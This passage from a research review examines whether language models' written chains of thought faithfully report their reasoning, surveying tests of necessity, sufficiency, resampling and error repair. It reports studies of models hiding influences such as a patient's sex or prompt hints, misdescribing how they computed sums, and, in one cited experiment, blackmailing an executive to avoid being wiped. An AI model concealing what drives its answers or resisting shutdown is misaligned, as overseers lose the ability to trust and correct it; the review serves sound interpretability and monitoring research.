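The clearest failures came from Qwen3-8B on the thyroid task. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct responses for which the model needed a chain, and an attribute called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The chains almost never stated either influence, and both scores were close to zero. On the other medical task, the scores for sex and age were also well below 1. The scores for a family history of anaemia and for an Olympic host city were also below 1, but not significantly.

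These percentages are averages over the records that passed the filters, not over all patients. They are also minimum estimates, so the true number of undisclosed influences may be higher.

The three other models, two from the Gemma-4 family and a smaller Qwen-3, also showed failures. On hinted multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B mentioned the hints too rarely, but it could pick the hinted option without a chain, so its reasoning could have been rationalisation. Unexpectedly, the smaller Qwen-3 and one of the Gemma models picked the hinted option on some questions only when they could reason first, and their scores on those questions were still below 1. So rationalisation doesn't explain every chain that omits a hint.

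#### Did the factor deserve a mention?

No chain of thought could include everything that affected an answer, so Bürger and colleagues expect it to include only the key factors. They assume a factor is key if it systematically pushes the model towards the answer and its total effect isn't tiny. They acknowledge that such a factor might instead decide many close cases without ever being central to the reasoning.

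The thyroxine attribute casts some doubt on this assumption. In the paper's example prompts, it is a sentence saying that the patient does *not* have a query about thyroxine use, which a doctor might not think worth mentioning. Requiring an effect on several records rules out a quirk of one prompt, but every record uses the same template, so the presence of that sentence could affect the model's answer in many records for some reason unrelated to medicine. The chain would still have left out something that changed the answer, but it would be odd to call that sentence a key factor in the diagnosis. The patient's sex is a stronger example, since a reader could well want to know whether it affected a diagnosis.

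The tasks are also benign, so the results don't show how often a model would leave out a motive for misbehavior. The results don't cover models above 31 billion parameters either, and those models may not need written reasoning for these tasks.

### An influence that passes through the chain

The patient's sex could have affected the diagnosis in two ways. The model might have needed its chain for the laboratory values and then taken the patient's sex into account in a single pass at the end. This direct route would explain why the chain didn't mention it. Alternatively, the patient's sex might have changed the reasoning itself.

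To find out, Bürger and colleagues took chains that the model had written without the attribute for records of compensated hypothyroidism. They cut each chain where the model's forced answer had settled. They then put the attribute back into the prompt, kept the chain and its hidden states unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the correct diagnosis rose. If the model could add the attribute's influence at the end, this direct effect should have been about as large as the total effect. It was about 7 per cent of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine query.

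Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the chain without being stated there, which puts these failures at Level 2 or above. In a second version of the test, the researchers fixed only the chain's text and let the model recompute the hidden states with the attribute in view. The effect was then about 8 per cent of the total for the patient's sex and 22 per cent for the thyroxine query. So the hidden states don't account for most of the influence either, and the attribute apparently led the model to write different reasoning.

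The percentages are imprecise because they come from only 13 records for one attribute and 14 for the other. The test also adds the attribute after the model has settled on an answer, when the addition may be less likely to change that answer, so the test could understate the direct effect. Adding the attribute earlier wouldn't easily fix this, because the model may not yet have reasoned far enough to reach the diagnosis.

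Bürger and colleagues suggest three possible mechanisms. The attribute may subtly bias the reasoning. The model may use it implicitly, for example by applying the reference range for men without saying so. Or the model may reason about the attribute explicitly in its internal computation without writing it down. Their experiments don't distinguish between these mechanisms.

### Why nobody can point to the chains

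Suppose the model gives 1,000 correct diagnoses and the patient's sex influenced at least 190 of them. We still don't know which ones. We could rerun each question without the patient's sex and see whether the answer changes, but with random sampling it may change by chance.

Fixing the random seed or setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this. Deleting a sentence can still change the rest of a long chain of reasoning, just as renaming the ship's captain changed the end of the story. The answer may therefore change even if the model treats the deleted fact as irrelevant.

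Bürger and colleagues also argue that two different seeds can produce exactly the same chain when the factor is present, while removing the factor may change the answer under one seed but not the other. The test would then label one of the two identical chains as influenced and the other as not influenced. These labels make sense as a description of the two runs, because the random numbers differ, but not of how the model used the factor, because the model received the same text and did the same computation both times.

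Redundant evidence adds to the uncertainty. In another of their examples, a model always diagnoses correctly when it has a certain laboratory value, and half the time without it. The model may have relied on the value every time, with other evidence as a backup in half the cases, or it may have relied on it only half the time.

For these reasons, Bürger and colleagues make claims only about the whole distribution of chains. Their results prove that some chains leave out an influence, but not which ones. Guan and colleagues point out one exception. If the answer never occurs without the factor, the factor made the difference every time the answer occurs with it. They recommend tasks where the answer is rare without the factor, such as open-ended questions instead of multiple choice.

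### Is an incomplete account unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava had already argued that a chain can be faithful even if it doesn't name an influence. In their view, written reasoning compresses a computation spread across the whole model, so it has to leave things out. A chain can accurately describe part of that computation without mentioning the hint that triggered it. They call such a chain incomplete. This differs from completeness as a condition on the direct route, which the thyroid chains come fairly close to meeting because little of the attributes' influence bypassed them.

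Zaman and Srivastava have some evidence that resembles the later result of Bürger and colleagues. They gave three small models hints in the form of a professor's opinion, a tag in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking an option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain didn't mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of cases. The researchers then replaced the chains that didn't mention it with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent for one model with the black squares. The chains whose replacement changed the answer were necessary by this looser test, even though they left out an influence.

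The metadata tag, which gives the answer away, mostly affected the answer directly, while the black squares mostly affected it through the chain. A chain that doesn't mention a hint can therefore be either a rationalisation or reasoning that the model used.

Their other argument is weaker. They sampled 128 chains per question to see whether more attempts would lead a model to mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B, but below 0.5 for the other two small models. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But 16 chains would also give a 0.9 chance of at least one mention if each chain had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, and someone who read a single chain would then usually learn nothing about it.

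The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was unreliable too. When the researchers checked it, only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. They repeated the test with the dots on chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusion held. They did not run a similar check on the figures for repeated attempts, where a single false detection among 16 chains counts as a success.

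Zaman and Srivastava seem to be right on the main point. Leaving out a cause is different from describing a false one, and if an influence affects the answer through the chain, the chain has at least some connection with how the model reached that answer. But how serious the omission is depends on what the text implies. A chain that presents the laboratory values as the whole reason for a diagnosis misleads the reader if the diagnosis also depended on the patient's sex, even if each step did contribute.

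Guan and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking only whether a monitor can identify the property it is looking for. In their example, a model does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought isn't a full record of the computation, but a monitor that knows the same fact can follow it. Some omissions about a patient's sex might be harmless in the same way. If the model applies the reference range for men without saying so and then calls a value high, a doctor could recognise which range it used. But if being male merely makes the model more inclined towards one diagnosis, the doctor can't tell that from the text.

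## How well the tests recognise faithful and unfaithful reasoning

We can check a test of faithfulness only on chains whose faithfulness we already know. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful chains, describes two substitutes. Researchers can construct cases in which they control the model's reasons, or they can ask experts to judge ordinary chains. Researchers have tried both, and tests based on necessity did badly on both.

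### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built their test cases by changing the facts a model relies on. In one example, the question is whether Rihanna is a singer. They changed one copy of the model to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons, so an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

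The researchers then gave one copy both explanations and checked which one a test scored higher. A test's diagnosticity is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced this measure. Random guessing would get 0.5.

In the main experiments, the prompt contained the new facts, and the explanations were synthetic to ensure that they mentioned the edited fact. Four of the tests were versions of those by Lanham and colleagues. Each test changed the explanation in one way, by cutting off a third of it, replacing it with dots, inserting a mistake or rewording it, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed in either direction. A larger change counted as a sign of a more faithful explanation, except in the rewording test, where a smaller change did. The table gives the diagnosticity of each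 test for Qwen-2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B.

| Test | Checking a fact | Analogies | Counting objects | Combining several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Rewording | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

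Rewording was the most reliable test, with five of its eight scores significantly above 0.5. No test did better than chance on every task in both models.

Even the two best scores, Qwen's 0.752 and 0.824 on checking facts, fell to 0.484 and 0.459 when the researchers edited the model's weights instead of its prompt, and to 0.504 and 0.475 when the model wrote its own explanations. The test with dots scored only 0.299 on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Zaman and Srivastava report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods on this task, but most of that correlation comes from two other tests that scored near zero under both.

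One of those two tests is simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer. This is close to informational sufficiency. The formula counts a tie as a failure, which makes the test's scores, between 0.005 and 0.077, look far worse than guessing. Ties are expected because both explanations in a pair lead to the same answer and can help the second model equally, but the test still fails to identify the faithful explanation.

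The low scores for Gemma may come from the assumption that a faithful explanation is necessary. The edited fact stayed in the prompt throughout the test, so the model can still read it there after an explanation that repeats it is deleted, and the answer may change little. An unfaithful explanation makes a claim that appears nowhere else, so deleting it may change the answer more. The faithful explanation would then look less necessary than the unfaithful one. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that some of the differences between the models may instead come from how the models react to truncated explanations, which may be nonsense.

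Their cases are not equally sound either. To check the edits, they tested whether the edited model gave the faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, so the scores in the analogy column are weak evidence of how well the tests work.

### Chains that people have judged

For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts in language-model reasoning labelled more than 1,000 chains from four models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The experts labelled each chain independently, discussed the cases on which they disagreed or felt unsure, and discarded those they couldn't settle. Their final agreement was high, as expected from this procedure.

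Shen and colleagues compared eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains using the F1 score, which rewards catching unfaithful chains and penalises false alarms. On algebra problems, inserting mistakes scored 66.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and 59.2 for Qwen-2.5-7B, while removing steps scored 46.2 for Llama and 22.7 for Qwen. About 22 per cent of Llama's chains and 26 per cent of Qwen's were unfaithful, so flagging every chain would have scored about 36 and 41. Removing steps therefore did worse for Qwen than flagging every chain. Shen and colleagues conclude that altering a chain is informative only when the edit affects a step on which the answer depends, and that redundancy makes such tests unreliable.

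*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used the same labels to examine a graded version of step removal, which deletes each step in turn and averages the absolute change in the probability of the answer. Its AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, was 0.349 on 633 chains, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Step removal therefore scored the unfaithful chain higher about two times out of three.

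The result was slightly worse, at 0.333, for chains with correct answers. Deleting a step changed the answer's probability by an average of 0.230 in faithful chains and 0.405 in post hoc ones. The test was close to guessing, at 0.470, for chains with wrong answers.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a model that has written a justification for an answer it couldn't otherwise reach depends on the text. The test therefore understates how necessary the faithful chain is and ranks it below the unfaithful one. Something similar may explain why the masking measure ranked two models in the wrong order in Jia and colleagues' experiment.

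They also tried the test on chains that didn't depend on human labels. They took problems a model had answered wrongly, hinted at the right answer, and kept the chains that reached it without mentioning the hint. The AUROC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. But the faithful chains used for comparison came from problems the model had solved unaided, where deletions should matter little. The researchers accept that this result mainly replicates their explanation. The model also solved 59 per cent of the problems it had first answered wrongly in a single new attempt without the hint, so the hint may have made no difference to many of these chains.

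Angdembay and colleagues also cite *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026), which reports AUROCs below chance for tests that alter the chain. That study used constructed cases too, so two annotators' opinions aren't the only evidence for the inversion.

The annotators' opinions are limited because the annotators could see the text but not the process that produced it. They looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, most commonly a skipped step, so they would have no reason to reject the flawless squaring in the recall case. A language model judging a chain has access to the same signs. In the tests by Angdembay and colleagues, GPT-4o mini reached an AUROC of 0.782 as a judge, better than any test that altered the text. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave 0.696. Part of GPT-4o mini's success may come from matching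 people's idea of what unfaithful reasoning looks like.

Constructed cases can also be poor substitutes for ordinary ones. Angdembay and colleagues had models justify an answer they had been given, then trained simple classifiers to recognise these chains from the models' hidden states. The classifiers worked on the constructed chains but failed on chains that people had labelled unfaithful. Classifiers trained on the hinted chains did somewhat better, though not for every model and source of questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out more generally that each version of the truth used in such studies is tied to particular tasks and constructions.

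### Unnatural text

Barez and colleagues warned that removing a sentence from a chain can change a model's answer only because the chain then reads oddly. When this happens, measured necessity is too high. Unreadable replies also make measured necessity too high, and they probably caused o4-mini's below-chance sufficiency scores.

Inserting unnatural text can also make a test understate the effect of the reasoning, because the model may disregard the text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Branches*, using a fictional office where a model learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some of the model's chains lead to blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, by expressing doubt or ethical concern, for example. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or from the same model in a different context,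 barely changed the rate of blackmail. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and chose one with the intended meaning. Sentences chosen this way had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

A tester who used only handwritten edits would therefore have underestimated how much the text influenced the decision. However, the two kinds of sentence differed less in their immediate effects than in their final ones. The model changed its plan straight after 67.4 per cent of its own sentences and 64.7 per cent of the handwritten ones. Its own sentences may also have been more specific to the situation, so their advantage may not come entirely from sounding natural.

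### Repair

Models don't seem good at recognising that someone has tampered with their reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found very modest accuracy, and models did about as well with other models' chains as with their own. Asking them directly is also an imperfect test, because models tend to say yes to such questions, as *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) notes.

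But a model can correct a mistake without suspecting tampering. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning and let the model continue. In one case the reasoning carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. Three DeepSeek-R1 models recovered in this way in 55 to 78 per cent of cases on grade-school word problems, and corrected the error in writing in fewer than 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B more often corrected it in writing.

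This kind of repair lowers measured necessity. Because the answer survives the corruption, the model appears to have ignored its chain, although it may have read the faulty line and recalculated it. To check whether the models were solving the problem again from the question, Phan and colleagues hid the question. Some answers were still right when the reasoning was wrong. This doesn't fully rule out a fresh solution, since a chain usually repeats the numbers in the problem.

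Models rarely repaired their own errors in this way. In ordinary runs of the 8-billion-parameter R1 model on the same kind of problem, 1.9 per cent had wrong reasoning but a right answer, and 15.6 per cent had both wrong. About one wrong chain in nine therefore ended in a correct answer. Some of the contrast arises because the researchers injected errors into easy and hard problems alike, whereas a model's own errors occur mostly on problems it finds hard. Still, a test with injected errors can make answers look much less dependent on the reasoning than they are when the model makes its own errors.

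The amount of repair varies between models:

- In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step typically lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 per cent, but had no effect on the large Qwen3-235B.
- *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some self-correction in every model tested, yet all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.
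- Four older open models solved fewer than 40 per cent of problems even with the error located for them, according to *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026).

Suppose a corrupted step would change each of two models' answers 80 per cent of the time if neither model could repair the error. If one model repairs half of these errors and the other repairs none, their measured necessity is 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. Comparing these scores could wrongly suggest that the first model relies less on its written reasoning, when it is only better at repairing errors.

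### Resampling from the same point

A tester can have the model write something else from just before a sentence, instead of deleting the sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose 10 mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started again from just before it.

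A new sentence may just repeat the old one in other words. They therefore kept only the replacements whose meaning differed enough from the original, as judged by a model that measures the similarity of sentences. With A as the final answer, s as the original sentence and t as its replacement, they define

counterfactual importance = D( p(A | t, where t differs in meaning from s) ∥ p(A | s) )

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score isn't a probability of necessity (PN), because it is positive even for a sentence that makes the original answer less likely. For such a sentence, the excess fraction would give a lower bound of zero for PN.

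Without the filter, repetitions would lower the score. If 90 of the 100 replacements mean the same as the original and lead to the same answers, the unfiltered score can be at most a tenth of the filtered one. The filter removes this downward error but leaves only 10 continuations to estimate the effect. Bogdan and colleagues warn that such estimates vary a lot. Because the divergence can't be negative, the noise also tends to raise it.

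#### Plans and calculations

The researchers compared this score with the older method of stopping after each sentence and forcing an answer. By that method, calculations mattered most. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had the most influence, and calculations had less. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern.

One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three and the answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer did not detect the effect of this decision at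 all, because the model had chosen a good method but hadn't yet carried it out.

The model may still need the calculations that receive lower scores. Once it has written that it will square 99, nearly every continuation will include 99² = 9801. Resampling therefore assigns importance to the plan and little to the squaring, even if deleting the result and forcing an answer would make the model fail. Deletion tests whether the model needed the line. Resampling compares the line's effect with that of other lines the model might have written, so it gives lower necessity scores to steps that earlier text makes almost inevitable.

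#### Content that comes back

The filter examines only the replacement sentence, so the deleted idea can return a few lines later. This redundancy, which also occurs when a model rewrites a deleted step, lowers measured necessity. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled each time the idea returned and counted the attempts needed to remove it. They then calculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back.

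In the blackmail experiment, statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Before this correction, all types of sentence had seemed about equally important, but afterwards sentences that set out a plan seemed more important than the others. However, continuations in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways. If the model drops a plan because its reasoning has moved to another topic, the new topic may be what changes the answer, in which case the plan's measured necessity will be too high.

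Resampling avoids most of the unnatural text that deletion creates, but it doesn't solve the problem of overdetermined answers. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle sentences with independent sufficient causes. In the double computation, a model resampled from just before the first method may use the second instead, so the first would still score close to zero.

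## What faithfulness should require: necessity, sufficiency, either or both

In several of the experiments with known or labelled chains, unfaithful chains looked more necessary than faithful ones. Better edits might remove some of those errors, but not all of them if faithfulness doesn't require necessity in the first place. Six chains help to compare the possible requirements:

- A needed chain, as in the single computation of 99² + 99 + 1.
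- A rationalisation, as in the recall case.
- An idle report. The model squares 99 and does the additions internally, then writes down those same steps. It would have answered 9901 whatever it wrote.
- A chain with a backup. The model takes 9901 from its chain, but would have recalled it if the chain had been missing.
- A coded chain. The model can't do the sum without writing, but it has learned to write intermediate results 100 too low. It writes 9701, then 9800, then the correct total, 9901.
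- A chain with an omission. The model has to write in order to diagnose a patient. The patient's sex changes what it writes, but the text never says so.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports a case close to the needed chain. When the researchers changed an intermediate value in a multiplication, the model wrote 8493 × 7 = 59471 instead of 59451, as they had predicted. Its later steps changed too.

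For a single question at temperature zero, with an empty chain as the baseline, PN and PS can't disagree about a chain that led to the answer. Either both are 1, or PN is 0 and PS is undefined. The choice between necessity and sufficiency therefore matters only if "sufficient" means something else, such as that a reader can tell the answer from the chain, or that a step can produce the answer when the steps before it are corrupt.

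### The case for necessity

The argument for requiring necessity has two premises. The first is that if a model would have given the same answer without its chain, the chain didn't help produce that answer. The second is that a chain that didn't help produce an answer doesn't describe how the model reached it.

The chain with a backup is a counterexample to the first premise, because the model did take its answer from the text. No score based only on the answers with and without the chain can distinguish this case from a rationalisation.

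The same problem affects the scheme in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, which assumes that if single steps matter, the chain must improve accuracy. But a model might follow its chain closely on a task it could do equally well without one. Deleting a step could then change its answers even though the chain didn't improve accuracy. Some chains with backups would show this combination, which the paper expects not to occur.

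The second premise claims more than the researchers who first ran these tests did. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, quote Lanham and colleagues, who wrote that if reasoning is post hoc, there is "no strong reason to believe that such reasoning would be faithful". This claim is about evidence, and lacking a strong reason to believe a report is different from having a reason to reject it, especially since the idle report is true.

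### Does necessity penalise competence?

A stronger model may write the same chain of thought as a weaker one without needing it to reach the answer, and a test of necessity would then rate the stronger model as less faithful. Lanham and colleagues found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied.

Bentham and colleagues examined the measure behind that trend, how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain. They applied it to three families of open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Some weak models gave the same answer both times only because they favored a particular letter. To correct for this, the researchers divided the rate of agreement by how often the model, answering without a chain, picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score was closely related to accuracy, with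 an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.025 for the uncorrected one. The researchers reject the idea that a more accurate model must have less faithful chains, and they advise against using the measure.

Part of this correlation is arithmetic. If a model gets 95 per cent of questions right with a chain and 95 per cent right without one, its answers must agree at least 90 per cent of the time. Shuffling the options adds to the effect, because an accurate model picks a different letter when the right option moves, so its rate of agreement is divided by a smaller number than that of a model that always picks "A". Both effects raise the score regardless of what the chains contain.

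The harder question is whether a capable model's chain describes what the model does internally. Bentham and colleagues suggest that such a model may hold the content of the chain in its weights, and they propose disturbing the relevant weights to see whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava used a test of this kind, developed by Tutek and colleagues, in which a model is trained to forget one step of its chain and then asked for the answer without any chain. The test applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain, where the chain would seem to have no effect if one only removed the text. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting some step changed the answer in at least half of the eligible chains, in every task and with every type of hint.

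The content of a step can be necessary even when the written step isn't. The result does not yet show that the chains accurately report how the model reached its answer. A chain passes if any one of its steps does, which favors long chains, and a model can rely on a fact without going through the written steps in order.

There is also evidence that models misreport how they do easy sums. Barez and colleagues describe an analysis in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining something like a lookup table with approximate addition. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. They classify such cases as incomplete, "lossy, not false", but if the model did no carrying, its description seems false. Requiring necessity therefore unfairly rejects a true report that the model didn't need to reach its answer, but ordinary-looking working from a capable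 model isn't enough to show that its report is true.

### Sufficiency, and counting either one

One argument for sufficiency is that an explanation should show why the model gave this answer and not another. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that, in practice, a chain of thought has enough detail if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. They don't offer this as a definition of faithfulness, and it wouldn't work as one, because an observer could also reproduce the prediction from a rationalisation that played no part in producing it.

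Zhao and colleagues use sufficiency in the causal sense and credit a step if it is necessary, sufficient or both, on the premise that a step shouldn't lose credit because another step could have replaced it. Their score gives no credit to a rationalisation that the model ignores, but it does credit the chain with a backup, provided the model follows the altered numbers instead of relying on recall.

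The main problem for this approach is the idle report, a written step that accurately describes the model's computation but has no effect on its answer. On the MATH problem set, about 35 per cent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, and nearly 60 per cent of those written by Qwen3.6-35B had a True Thinking Score of 0.005 or less. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations. Zhao and colleagues infer that readers can't fully trust such text as the model's true computation. But if a model has already done a calculation internally, the written version may be an idle report. The low scores show that the model didn't use these steps, but they don't settle whether the steps are accurate.

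Requiring both necessity and sufficiency would exclude text that a model needs but that has no readable content. Barez and colleagues mention experiments in which filler, such as a row of dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed. The dots were necessary, but nobody could read an answer from them. But most ordinary chains of thought end by stating their answer, which makes them sufficient for a reader, so for them requiring both is the same as requiring necessity alone.

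### Adding completeness

Jia and colleagues require sufficiency, completeness and necessity together. Adding requirements can only exclude more chains, so the idle report and the chain with a backup, which already fail on necessity, still fail. The chain with an omission can still pass, because completeness here means only that the question has no influence on the answer except through the chain. When Bürger and colleagues tested this kind of omission, most of the influence did pass through the chain.

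Barez and colleagues mean something different by completeness. They set three main conditions for a faithful chain:

1. Its steps are causally relevant. If someone can replace an assertion with its negation and the answer stays the same, the assertion is irrelevant.
2. The conclusion causally depends on the reasoning, so a chain fails if the real reasons for the answer lay elsewhere.
3. The reasoning is complete, which means that it discloses every critical cause of the conclusion, though not every internal operation.

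The chain with an omission fails the third condition if the patient's sex was critical to the diagnosis. This seems right if the text presents the laboratory values as the whole explanation. But the condition may be impossible to meet when a model uses several routes at once. Barez and colleagues themselves argue that models do this, and that a single narrative can capture at most one of the routes. Zaman and Srivastava distinguish a chain that leaves a gap in its account of the one route the model took from a chain that describes one route properly but omits the others, though their experiments can't show which fault a chain has.

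Redundancy is also a problem for the necessity condition. Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model finds the square root of 144 and still answers 12 after someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12". They say that such steps violate causal relevance. But the model may have used the line when it was there and found the answer another way when it was gone.

Their general definition is less strict than their conditions. Under it, an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision. The idle report can meet this definition because the model did square 99 and add the rest. It fails the negation test, though, because changing a written line has no effect on the answer. The definition requires only that the text match the computation, not that it influence the answer.

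Barez and colleagues describe a weaker fallback standard, a "causal" chain, in which each written step corresponds to internal activity that affects later steps and the answer. Written reasoning that doesn't itself affect the answer might still meet this standard, since the internal activity can come before the writing. Checking whether a chain meets the standard requires access to the model's internals.

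### Text that a model uses but a reader misunderstands

The coded chain passes every test of causal influence. If the tester deletes it, the model fails, and if the tester changes 9800 to 9700, the model answers 9801. A reader would conclude that the model had squared wrongly and then corrected the error without writing the correction down, but the model relied on every line. Showing that a model used some text therefore doesn't establish what information the model took from it.

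The coded chain is an invented example, but experiments on small models suggest that reasoning can be useful without being a valid derivation. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on synthetic word problems whose solutions a program can check line by line. Training problems had at most 15 operations, and the hardest test problems had 23. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained on different kinds of chain.

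| Chains used for training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| 10 per cent of tokens shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| 30 per cent of tokens shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| Taken from unrelated problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |

The model trained on lightly shuffled chains wrote none that passed the checker, but it did as well as the model trained on valid chains. The model trained on unrelated chains did well only on short problems. On the longest, it scored little more than the 15 per cent it would have got by always answering "0". The models therefore seem to need relevant text for long problems, but the text doesn't seem to need a valid order. This is an inference from comparing models trained on different text, and Puduppully and colleagues say that they don't measure faithfulness.

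An invalid chain isn't necessarily misleading, either. With a tenth of the tokens out of place, a reader might still recover most of the calculation. The checker also requires each line to use the right quantities. If two quantities both equal 21 and a line adds the wrong one, the line fails even though the total is right. When the model trained on valid chains answered the hardest problems correctly, 31.6 per cent of its answers came with an invalid chain. More than half of those chains had correct syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a line used the wrong quantities.

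Unrelated text did much less harm in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to find paths through mazes, using records of a standard search algorithm as the reasoning. Models trained on records from other mazes performed about as well as those trained on the right ones, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. This is strong evidence against assuming that a chain is useful in training because of its apparent meaning. It doesn't show whether the trained models could have found the paths without writing the irrelevant text.

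### Requiring only an accurate description

Faithfulness could also require neither necessity nor sufficiency, only that the chain accurately describe the computation that produced the answer. The idle report and the chain with a backup would then be faithful, but the coded chain would not.

The description is hard to check because existing measures of faithfulness are only proxies, as *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out.

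A description can also be accurate by luck. Suppose a model writes the squaring method for every sum of this kind because its training data did. When the model does square internally, the chain is true, but it would have written the same chain if it had recalled the answer, so a reader has no reason to trust the next one. It would be better to require that the text depend on the computation, so that a model that reached 9901 differently would have written something different. Like necessity, this condition is counterfactual, but it concerns the computation's influence on the text rather than the text's influence on the answer.

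The table applies each requirement to the six chains. Necessity means that removing the whole chain changes the answer, and sufficiency means that a reader can tell the answer from the text. The "either" column uses the altered steps of Zhao and colleagues.

| Chain | Necessity, or both | Sufficiency | Either | All three (Jia and colleagues) | Conditions of Barez and colleagues | Accurate description |
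|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed chain | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Rationalisation | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Idle report | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Chain with a backup | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Coded chain | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Chain with an omission | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Disputed |

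The coded chain fails in the column for Barez and colleagues because their definition requires a correct description. The last entry is disputed because Zaman and Srivastava would call the chain incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful.

### Comparing the logic of the text with the model's dependence

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look for a mismatch between the steps a conclusion should rest on and the steps the model's prediction depends on. They first use a capable language model to identify, for each step in the chain, a smallest set of earlier steps from which that step follows, given the question. They then measure how much the original model's prediction changes when the model can see only those supporting steps, and when it can see no earlier steps.

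For an answer A, let S be the supporting steps and R all the other steps. The two kinds of dependence are

D₁ = I(A; R | question, S)

D₂ = I(A; S | question)

and unfaithfulness is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂), the share of the model's dependence that the logic of the text doesn't account for. The score for a whole chain adds up the same quantities over every step and the answer. Inefficiency is the share of all this dependence that belongs to steps from which no line of support leads to the answer. A model that really follows a pointless detour can therefore be faithful but inefficient.

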